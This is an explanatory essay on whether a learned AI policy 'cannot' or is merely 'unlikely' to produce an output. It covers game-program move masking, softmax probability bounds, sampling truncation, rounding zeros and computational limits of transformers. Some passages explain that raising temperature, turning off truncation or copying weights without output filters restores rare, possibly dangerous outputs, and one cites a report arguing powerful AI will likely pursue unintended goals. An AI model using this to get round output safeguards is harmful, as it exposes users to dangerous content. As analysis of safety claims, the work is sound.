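# Impossible or merely unlikely: two kinds of safety claim about what a learned AI policy will output

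## What "cannot" and "unlikely" mean for a learned policy

A claim that an AI system will not produce a certain output can rest on architectural impossibility or statistical unlikelihood. An output is architecturally impossible when the system's structure excludes it, so that its probability is exactly zero for every input the claim covers. It is statistically unlikely when its probability is positive but small for a stated policy and distribution of inputs. A policy is the learned rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action, given the input so far. A chess program contains a policy, and a language model is one. People who argue about AI safety make both kinds of claim, often in the same loose words ("it can't do that", "it would never do that"), but only the second kind depends on a probability that changes when somebody rewords the prompt or trains the system further.

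Programs that play board games give clear examples of both impossible and merely unlikely outputs. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network has one output slot for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so more than 99% of the slots are usually set to exactly zero.

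AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a five-game Go match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that its 37th move in the second game was legal but so odd that commentators at first took it for a mistake. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Lee's 78th move in game four had the same 1 in 10,000 rating, and he won that game, his only win of the match.

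The figure describes human play. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" but doesn't specify by whom. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that, by AlphaGo's own calculations, this was the chance of a player selecting the move. The number probably came from a network within AlphaGo that DeepMind had trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what an expert would do.

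AlphaGo used that prediction to guide a search, a long series of simulated continuations. Each simulation followed the move with the highest sum of two terms, its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the predicted human probability of the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with P = 0.5 and 4,999 visits gets the same bonus as an untried move with P = 0.0001. A long search may therefore try the improbable move, and then visit it more often if the results are good. At the end, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. Move 37 was rare under the policy that imitates humans, but it was the preferred choice under the policy that AlphaGo followed. The search cannot reach an illegal move this way, because it stores a P only for legal ones.

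### From scores to outputs

A neural network consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is its fixed structure: the layers, their sizes, and the list of outputs it has slots for. The weights are the numbers inside that structure, and training sets them.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where z(i) is the logit of token i. Since the exponential of any finite number is positive, every token gets a positive probability. A decoding rule then picks the next token. It may sample from the probabilities, sample after removing the least probable tokens, or always take the most probable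 one.

The numbers below are invented. They show a model with a vocabulary of four tokens after the prompt "Take the tablets with".

| Token | Logit | Softmax probability | After dropping tokens below 1% | Always taking the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 6 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| food | 5 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 0 |
| milk | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| bleach | −4 | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |

Plain random sampling produces "bleach" about once in 31,000 tries. The 1% cut-off reduces that probability to exactly zero and hardly changes the other three. The set of outputs with a probability above zero is called the support of the distribution. Here it has four members under plain sampling, three under the cut-off and one under the top-token rule. With a finite list of tokens, an output with probability zero never occurs, although a continuous quantity can take a value that had probability zero.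 A fifth word, "juice", has no row and no logit, and the model cannot assemble it from its other tokens.

### What "can" holds fixed

Whether this model can write "bleach" is a question of the same form as one the philosopher David Lewis dealt with in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). Lewis held that saying something can happen means that its happening is compatible with certain facts. The context settles which facts, though often not firmly enough. An ape cannot speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but he could not relative to a larger set of facts, which included his never having learned the language. The only error would be to switch from one set to the other in the middle of an argument.

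For a learned policy, the sets of facts have a natural order. If we hold only the architecture fixed, a system can produce anything that some setting of its weights would make it produce. The architecture corresponds to the larynx. AlphaGo had two policy networks with the same structure. DeepMind trained the first to predict human moves, copied its weights into the second, and then trained the second on games against earlier versions of itself until it beat the first more than 80% of the time. In the architectural sense, each network could do whatever the other could, and so could a network with the same structure and random weights.

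The architecture excludes some outputs. AlphaZero's chess policy has output slots only for slides of up to seven squares in eight directions, knight's jumps, and pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. It has no slot for a jump of three squares forward and one sideways, so it cannot output that move whatever its weights are.

If the weights are also fixed, the claim is about one trained model. A commentator's post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), shows why this matters. The move was plainly not inevitable across training runs, since chance entered the training at several points and self-play might never have explored moves of that kind. Even with the trained program fixed, some chance remains in the search, for instance in the quick random playouts that help to judge a position. The post concludes that AlphaGo could easily have chosen a different move. That may be right,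 but the post reports no reruns of the position to show how likely this was.

The decoding rule can make an unlikely output impossible. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations per move and chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count, while in matches it played the most visited move. A move with a single visit therefore had about a 1 in 800 chance of being played in training, but no chance in a match with the same visit counts.

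Whether an output is possible also depends on the prompt. Under the 1% cut-off, "bleach" cannot be the next token after "Take the tablets with", but it might well be the top token after "To whiten the grout, scrub it with", given the same weights and the same rule. A claim that an output is impossible therefore has to specify which inputs it covers, and a claim that covers all inputs needs a reason that does not depend on the input.

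Finally, the software around the network can rule out outputs. AlphaZero's output has a slot for a bishop sliding straight ahead, because all pieces share the sliding slots, but the mask rules the move out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes a Chinese chess program in which the network gives a fixed-length list of raw scores or probabilities and a separate function filters it for legal moves. Anyone who copies the weights without the filter has a system that can play illegal moves. For a language model, the surrounding software may include output filters and limits on the tools the model may call, and these protections are also lost if someone copies only the weights.

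If we also fix the random seed, the number that determines every "random" draw, exactly one output can occur and all the others "cannot", which makes the word useless. Lewis answered this too, writing that fatalists count facts that people normally leave out when asking what a person can do, especially facts about what will happen.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, thinks that Lewis himself was not careful enough here, and gives the example of a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. It follows that nobody closed it that day, but not that a passer-by with working hands could not have. Similarly, if a certain output never appears in a million test runs, that may be good evidence that the output is rare, but it does not show that the policy cannot produce it.

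Garrett also objects to Lewis's account of "can" itself, if "compatible" means logically compatible. Logic alone does not stop a person who has never learned Finnish from speaking it, so Lewis's own example fails. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with any number of irrelevant facts, such as who is President, none of which gives anyone the ability. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to a neural network, because the weights, prompt and decoding rule together determine the output probabilities, and we can calculate whether an output is compatible with them. The second objection still applies in full. Knowing that an architecture permits an output is like knowing from a throat examination that someone is physically able to speak Finnish. It gives us no reason to expect the output, so it cannot support a move from "nothing rules this out" to "this is coming".

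Garrett adds that Lewis tried a different analysis in notes found after his death, on which a person can do something if no obstacle prevents it, and an obstacle must persist through small changes in circumstances. Garrett finds that this misses inabilities without a causal obstacle, such as the inability to sit and stand at once. The analysis still has some appeal as a test for safety claims, since a barrier that disappears when the user rephrases a question would not count as an obstacle.

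### Three things that "unlikely" may measure

"Unlikely" needs the same care, because at least three different quantities go by that name.

One is the probability of an output given a single prompt. The 0.003% for "bleach" is an example. So is the 1 in 10,000 for move 37, which is the probability of that move in a single board position under a policy that imitates human experts.

"Unlikely" can also describe an average over many prompts. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves correctly predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of the positions that DeepMind had held back from training. That figure covers some positions where the expert's move is obvious and others where the network will nearly always miss. For an output y, the average is Σ D(x) · π(y | x), where D(x) is the fraction of prompts that are x and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y after x. Very different policies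 can have the same average. Suppose one model produces a dangerous output half the time on one prompt in a million and never otherwise, while another produces it once in two million tries whatever the prompt. Both average 1 in 2 million, but a person who knows the bad prompt needs about two attempts to get the dangerous output from the first model and about two million to get it from the second.

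The remaining quantity is an assessor's degree of belief, or credence, about which policy training has produced. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report that looks ahead from the AI systems of 2024, is about a probability of this kind. It argues that training on outward behaviour leaves a system's goals underdetermined, so a powerful AI built by current methods will probably pursue goals that nobody intended. It concludes that an aligned or safely constrained powerful AI is "not impossible" but unlikely with those methods. This probability describes assessors' uncertainty about weights that are fixed once training ends, not variation across samples or prompts. The report's confidence in its own claims is also a credence. Its authors are fairly sure of most of the individual claims but think some sections probably contain mistakes.

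The difference matters when a model is used repeatedly. Suppose a model is known to fail in 0.5% of uses, independently each time. Over 1,000 uses, it is about 99% certain to fail at least once. Now suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a model never fails, but sees a 1% chance that it fails half the time. The chance of failure on the first use is again 0.5%, but the chance of any failure over 1,000 uses is only about 1%. If the model does fail, it will probably do so about 500 times. A safety argument that gives a 0.5% chance of failure therefore needs to specify which case it describes.

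### What the data contained and what the policy does

The training distribution is how often outputs occur in the training data, and the policy distribution is how often the trained model emits them. These can differ in both directions, so an output that is common in the data may be unlikely from the model, and one that is absent from the data may be likely.

An output can be probable even if it never appeared in the training data. A network uses the same weights to compute the scores for every input, rather than looking up past examples, so training on some examples also affects the scores for inputs that no example contained. A model that has learned to add will put most of its probability on 8,861 after "7,342 + 1,519 =", even if no one has ever written that sum down.

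AlphaZero is a more extreme case because it had no human games to learn from. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that it independently discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and played them frequently during training. It started from random play, which gives every legal opening some small probability. Self-play could raise that probability when the games went well, but it could not raise the probability of an illegal opening, which stayed at zero.

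Conversely, later training can make an output rare even though it was common in the data. AlphaGo is a mild example. Its search worked better with the network trained to imitate humans than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues suppose that this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one. If they are right, self-play lowered the probability of some moves that experts often played.

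Safety training deliberately uses the same mechanism. Language models learn from text that contains plenty of insults and dangerous advice, and a model that merely continued text would reproduce them in the settings where people write them. Developers therefore train the model further by rewarding other answers, which lowers the logits of the unwanted tokens. In the invented table, lowering the logit of "food" from 5 to −5 reduces its probability from 26% to about 1 in 63,000. Developers can make this adjustment only on the prompts they train on. They have to test how far it extends to other prompts, which depends on the same generalisation that let the model add two numbers it had never seen together. The token also stays in the support, because in exact arithmetic softmax gives it a positive probability at any finite logit.

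## Which outputs the network and its decoding rule exclude

Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability, so training can make an unwanted token rarer but not impossible. Its probability depends mainly on the gap between its logit and the highest logit, and less on the vocabulary size.

The softmax formula gives limits in both directions. Let z_max be the highest logit. None of the V exponentials in the denominator exceeds exp(z_max), so the denominator is at most V · exp(z_max), and therefore

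p(i) ≥ exp(z(i)) / (V · exp(z_max)) = exp(−gap) / V.

The denominator also includes exp(z_max), so p(i) is at most exp(−gap). For a gap of 30 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the upper limit is about 9 × 10^−14 and the lower limit about 10^−18. A service that emitted a billion tokens per second, all from this one distribution, would produce the token about once in three hours at the upper limit and about once in 34 years at the lower one. The probability is near the upper limit when one token has almost all the probability, and near the lower limit when almost all the other tokens tie at z_max.

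Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a bound of the same form for attention, the part of a language model that uses softmax to set how much each earlier token counts. Their bound includes the temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. Many services let users choose the temperature when they sample text. Raising it to 2 shrinks a gap of 30 to 15, which raises the lower limit from 10^−18 to 3 × 10^−12, a factor of about three million, without changing the weights or the prompt.

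They also show that the gap in attention is bounded. A finite vocabulary means that only finitely many different vectors can enter the network, and continuous layers then keep everything they compute within a bounded region, however long the prompt is. The output logits are bounded for the same reason, so in exact arithmetic every trained model of this kind has a positive minimum probability that holds for all tokens and all prompts.

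Some architectures guarantee every token a minimum probability. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes a final layer that replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30). The result always lies between −30 and 30, so any two logits differ by less than 60. With a vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens, softmax therefore excludes no token and gives each a probability of at least 3 × 10^−32, after every prompt and for every setting of the weights. The Gemma documentation lists no such cap for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but a copy of a Gemma 4 configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the cap of 30 again.

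The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it (*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, 2019). Since each of these probabilities is positive, their product is too, so plain sampling can in principle produce any string the vocabulary can spell. If all 20 tokens of a string have a gap of 30, the lower limit on the string's probability is roughly 10^−360.

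That figure is usually far too pessimistic or far too reassuring, depending on the string's content. Often only the first token is improbable, and the rest are likely once it has been chosen. If the first token has a probability of 10^−18 and the other 19 have 90% each, the string has a probability of about 10^−19. But 20 ordinary tokens with a probability of 30% each also give a string with a probability of only 3.5 × 10^−11. A tiny probability for one exact wording is therefore normal and doesn't show that the model is unlikely to output the same content in other words.

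### Where exact zeros come from

An output has a probability of exactly zero if any part of it has no token in the network's vocabulary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the standard output layer as a matrix with one learned row per token. Multiplying each row by the network's final vector gives that token's logit. A symbol without a row has no logit, whatever the prompt and the weights, so the architecture itself excludes it. This rarely matters much for text, because many vocabularies include a token for every possible byte, which lets the model spell any text. A text model with no audio tokens cannot output a sound, but it can write a program that plays one.

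A length limit excludes every string longer than the limit. Usually the limit is a setting. For example, a developer might stop every answer after 500 tokens, which a user can get around by asking the model to continue. The architecture can also impose a limit, for instance if the network stores one learned vector per position and has none beyond position 4,096. Software can still drop the oldest text and continue generating, so this limits how much text the network can use at once but not how much it can write in total.

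Softmax gives an exact zero for any logit set to minus infinity. As Veličković and colleagues describe, a GPT-style network sets the attention logits of all later positions to minus infinity, so the computation at each position gives no weight to later text. This holds for every input and every setting of the weights. Software can do the same to output logits, as game programs do to mask illegal moves.

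Truncation is the most common source of token probabilities that are exactly zero during text generation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest. In the invented example of the tablets, "water" had 70.5%, "food" 25.9%, "milk" 3.5% and "bleach" 0.003%. Top-k with k = 2 keeps "water" and "food", and so does top-p with p = 0.95. Raising p to 0.99 adds "milk", and raising it above 0.99997 adds "bleach".

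Developers truncate mainly to keep text coherent. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 10^−7, together they account for 1% of draws, and a 500-token answer has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. Truncation prevents this by removing the whole tail of unlikely tokens, whether or not any of them is dangerous.

With k = 50 and a vocabulary of 100,000, top-k sampling excludes 99,950 tokens at every step. The excluded tokens depend on the prompt, so the rule alone does not exclude any particular token in every context. A string is possible only if each of its tokens is among the 50 kept at its step, but 20 steps still allow about 10^34 strings. Customers can also often change the truncation setting in their requests, and anyone who has the weights can turn truncation off.

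### Zeros from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough number rounds to zero. In float32, the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2^−149, or about 1.4 × 10^−45, and anything below half of that becomes zero. Software normally subtracts the top logit from all the logits before taking exponentials, so a token's exponential is exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the top logit and the token's own. This rounds to zero once the gap exceeds 150 · ln 2, which is about 104. Some processors treat every number below 2^−126 as zero to save time, which lowers the threshold to about 87. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials can also round a token's probability to zero if its gap is near the threshold.

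A gap of 30 is well within both limits. In float16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is 2^−24, the threshold is only about 17, so a token with a gap of 30 gets exactly zero. The same weights and prompt can therefore give a token positive probability in one format and zero in another. The cap in Gemma 2 prevents such zeros in float32 because its floor of 3 × 10^−32 is well above 2^−126 (about 10^−38).

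Even if a token's stored probability is positive, the sampling software may be unable to select it. JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, can draw a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution exactly, the draws match the softmax probabilities. But in float32, the largest noise value is about 16 by default, according to JAX's documentation. A token whose logit is 30 below the top one could be drawn only if the noise on the top token fell below −14, which has a probability of about exp(−1,200,000) under the Gumbel formula. In practice this sampler never draws the token, although softmax gives it a probability of at least 10^−18.

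According to JAX's documentation, float32 draws are biased for events with a probability below about 10^−7. An optional mode lowers this limit to about 10^−14 and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. When the arithmetic reduces an output's probability to zero, that zero is a poor safety barrier, because nobody chose which outputs to exclude and an engineer who changes the number format for speed may remove the barrier without noticing.

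### Output functions that allow zeros

A designer can replace softmax with a function that gives exact zeros. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows what has to change by treating a decoding rule as the choice of probabilities q that maximises the average score minus a penalty, λ · Ω(q). Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and Ω depends on how the probabilities are spread. A token's marginal value is its score minus λ times the slope of Ω with respect to that token's probability. At the best q, all tokens with positive probability have the same marginal value. A token can have zero probability only if its marginal value at zero is no higher than this common level.

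Softmax corresponds to the penalty Σ q log q. The slope of this penalty goes to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so the marginal value goes to plus infinity and no token can stay at zero. Sparsemax, an alternative output function, corresponds to ½ Σ q². Its slope at zero is zero, so a token with a score below the common level stays at exactly zero. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the top token gets all the probability, or tied top tokens share it.

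For λ = 1, the sparsemax probability of token i is max(z(i) − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The top token cannot have a probability above 1, so τ is at least z_max − 1. Any token whose logit is 1 or more below the highest therefore gets a probability of zero. In the tablets example, where the logits were 6, 5, 3 and −4, only "water" has a nonzero probability.

A network that ends in sparsemax can give tokens a probability of exactly zero because of its architecture, but its weights and the prompt determine which tokens get zero. If a different prompt narrows the gap between an excluded token's score and the highest score from 3 to 0.2, that token may get a positive probability. Anyone with the weights can also replace sparsemax with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability.

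### Tokens that can never come first

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so it can never output a token if no input gives that token the highest logit. The geometry of the output layer can cause this for some tokens.

The final vector that enters the output layer is much shorter than the model's vocabulary of tokens. In Olmo 3 8B, an open language model, it has 4,096 entries for a vocabulary of 100,352, so the logits cannot all vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the final vector is too short, the network cannot match the true distribution of next tokens in some contexts. This limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, excludes certain combinations of probabilities, but every remaining combination still gives each token a positive probability.

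The output layer also excludes most rankings of the tokens from least to most probable. In an example with four tokens and a final vector of two entries, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, show that only 12 of the 24 rankings can occur. With seven tokens and three entries, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, count 352 possible rankings out of 5,040. The layer's dimensions generally determine how many rankings can occur, and its weights determine which ones. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a small model, Pythia 70M, and found that after one more training step its output layer could not produce any of them.

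A token is unargmaxable if it cannot come first in any ranking the output layer allows. For example, if tokens A, B, C and D have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), and the final vector is (a, b), their logits are a, b, −a − b and 0. The first three add up to zero, so at least one is above zero unless all three are zero. D therefore never has the highest logit on its own, and it ties for first only when a and b are both zero.

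| Final vector | Logits of A, B, C, D | Top token | Softmax probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | four-way tie | 25% |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0 | A | 24.9% |
| (2, −1) | 2, −1, −1, 0 | A | 11.0% |
| (−3, −3) | −3, −3, 6, 0 | C | 0.25% |

The probability of D is 1 / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(−a − b) + 1). The three exponentials multiply to 1, and three positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least 3, so D's maximum probability is 1/4. D never appears if the decoding rule always takes the most probable token and breaks the four-way tie in favour of another token. Plain sampling can produce D, and so can top-k sampling with k = 2. For example, when the final vector is (2, −1), D ranks second and has a probability of 12% after rescaling.

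Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general result in *Stolen Probability*. If each weight vector is treated as a point, the convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A token whose point lies inside the hull always has a lower probability than at least one token on the hull, unless the final vector is zero, in which case all the tokens tie. This is because the inner point is a weighted average of points on the hull, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. An average is lower than the largest number in it unless all the numbers are equal. D is an inner point, at the centre of the triangle formed by A, B and C.

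Small changes to the weights can remove the exclusion. Moving D's vector from (0, 0) to (1, 1) puts it at a corner of the hull, and the final vector (1, 1) then makes D the top token. Many output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each logit. If D has a positive bias and the other tokens have none, D is the top token when a and b are close enough to zero. The exclusion of D therefore holds for one set of weights and one decoding rule, not for the architecture in general.

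### Whether real models have such tokens

Demeter and colleagues tested small language models trained on Wikipedia text, with final vectors of 50 to 200 entries, and found that words classified as inside the hull reached much lower probabilities than other words. Their method for detecting words inside the hull was approximate. They recorded the highest probability that each word ever reached on the training text and averaged this over the 500 highest-scoring words in each group. In their smallest model, the average was 0.004% for words inside the hull and 44.3% for the others. With 200 entries, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3% in a stronger type of model, and 0.113% and 99.0% in the weaker type. In both types, the average for words inside the hull rose with the length of the final vector.

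Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate test with an exact one. A token can come first only if some final vector gives it a higher logit than every other token. These conditions are linear inequalities, and a standard algorithm either finds a vector that satisfies them or proves that none exists. They ran the test on 150 public models, using a faster search first to find vectors for the easy tokens. They found unargmaxable tokens, which can never come first, in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2.

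Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments that rarely occur in text. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". A model can usually build the same text from other tokens, so losing one of these does little harm even when the decoding rule always picks the top token. The researchers did not test beam search, which is more common in translation and keeps several candidate strings at each step.

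Later work gives little reason to expect the problem in larger models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no unargmaxable words in two further models. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, with suitable weights, a final vector of two entries can give any token the highest probability, however large the vocabulary. If the weight vectors are placed around a circle, none lies inside the hull of the others, so a final vector that points towards a token's weight vector gives that token the highest logit.

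Training need not produce such convenient weights, but unargmaxable tokens are less likely when the vectors have many dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues note that random points in a high-dimensional space are likely to be corners of their hull, even when the points far outnumber the dimensions. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and supports this with tests on trained matrices. Unargmaxable tokens are therefore unlikely in large language models from 2025 or 2026, but nobody has ruled them out, as there seems to be no published token-by-token check of such a model.

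All of this concerns only the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the output layer may allow a ranking while the rest of the network never produces the final vector that ranking requires. Training may also fail to find weights that are known to exist. Godey and Artzi trained networks on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The architecture can represent this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. But training did not properly converge at any learning rate they tried when the vocabulary had 131,072 symbols and the final vector had 576 entries.

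### Continuous actions

A robot controller may output a number, such as the torque on a joint, instead of a token. A common design computes a mean and a standard deviation, then draws the torque from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with those parameters. The density is positive everywhere, so in exact arithmetic every range of torques, even an extreme one, has a positive probability. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, the torque exceeds 5 newton-metres about once in 3.5 million draws and 10 newton-metres about once in 10^23.

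Clipping the torque to the range from −2 to 2 newton-metres makes values outside that range impossible and moves their probability to the two limits. The controller then outputs exactly 2 newton-metres in 2.3% of draws, whereas before clipping any single exact value had a probability of zero. An engineer can change the limit if the control software does the clipping, but the limit is part of the architecture if the network's last layer squeezes every output into a fixed range. The limit applies to one action at a time. A wheel that receives 2 newton-metres at every step may keep speeding up, so a limit on torque does not by itself make any particular speed impossible.

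## When a model lacks the ability to produce the right output

People often say that a model cannot do something even when its vocabulary and decoding rule allow the right answer. Suppose a language model is asked to factor a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each. The model has tokens for all ten digits, so under plain sampling it has a positive probability of writing either prime. If it has no information about them and writes 309 random digits, the probability that it hits one of the two is 2 × 10^−309. A billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10^27.

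If a user pastes one of the primes into the prompt and asks for a copy, the model will probably produce it at the first attempt, but it has no way to work out the prime from the product. A model emits a string if the string appears in its output for any reason, and computes the string if it derives it from the input, so that a different product would lead it to a different, correct prime.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. UNIFORM can emit any text that a language model with the same vocabulary can emit, but they hold that it is able to do very little.

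Most claims of inability are therefore claims of extreme improbability. That is enough for safety if wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and the model has no better method than guessing. A four-digit PIN fails the first condition, since a random guess is right about once in 10,000 tries, and so does any question with four options. The second condition is usually harder to be sure of. If an assessor is 99.9% sure that a model has no method for finding the primes, the remaining 0.1% chance that it has one matters far more than the 10^−309 chance of guessing them.

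### What one pass through the network can compute

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a network cannot solve a problem. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers and then outputs a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that every problem such a network can solve in one pass is in a class called TC0. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and gates can output the majority value of their inputs.

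In a shell game with five cups, someone hides a ball under one cup, makes n swaps and asks where the ball is. Following the swaps in order takes n steps, but a transformer that must answer at once has the same number of layers for 10,000 swaps as for 10. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, some tasks of this kind lie outside TC0, as do deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a network and solving systems of linear equations.

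The proof shows that no setting of the weights lets the transformer give the right answer for inputs of every length. It doesn't exclude any particular output. On any given input, the transformer can still name the right cup, and a random guess does so one time in five. The proof also doesn't show at what length a particular model will start to fail.

The limit also weakens or disappears if the model is allowed to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the shell game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the intermediate tokens add to what the model can compute, depending on how their number grows with the input length n.

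| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All tasks like the shell game, and at most the problems solvable with memory proportional to n |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a directed path connects two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

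Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps helps. An overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists a tighter result that transformers with softmax attention remain within TC0 when they take that many steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof that a longer chain of thought lets a constant-depth transformer solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

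The positive results in the table show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard architecture. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. Both kinds of result allow numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text.

According to the overview, a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, which means it can run any algorithm, including one that tries every possible divisor in turn. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from factoring the 2,048-bit number, but the amount of computation required does. Trying every divisor would take more than 10^300 divisions, and no publicly known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to be practical. A limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass doesn't apply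 to a system that can write out its steps, still less to one that can write a program and run it.

### Low scores on ARC-AGI-2

Proofs of inability are rare, and people more often infer an inability from repeated failure. Results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that ARC Prize announced in March 2025, show how soon such an inference can turn out to be wrong. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and its later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Luck cannot explain the second score, since a grid of 10 by 10 cells can be filled in 10^100 ways using ten colours. The 3.0% was good evidence that o3, run in that way, seldom solved these puzzles, but the later score shows that it was not a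 limit on language models in general.

The two scores come from different models, so the later one doesn't show that o3 had a hidden ability. The rise is evidence only against claims about language models in general.

Sceptics may also credit the search procedures and tools around a model, or extra training on the puzzles, rather than next-token prediction. Some results from the 2025 ARC Prize contest fit this view. The first-place paper describes a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer and scored about 45% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The second-place system, which searches for programs that solve the puzzles and trains a language model on records of its own searches, scored 52% on ARC-AGI-1. The third trains a network from scratch on a single puzzle and scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These systems show that refinement and search can solve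 some puzzles without a large language model, but they don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%.

A model's benchmark score can change with the test set-up even when its weights stay the same. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark made up of games, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score tripled when the software kept its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

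According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that test software built for the benchmark is off limits but general settings available to all users are fair. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but a safety assessor needs one that allows more tools, because a person who wants a harmful answer has no reason to avoid tools that a benchmark forbids.

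### Planning a rhyme

Another common claim is that a model trained to predict the next token cannot plan ahead. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) attributes a more careful version to several researchers, including Yann LeCun, who argue that this kind of training is not conducive to planning.

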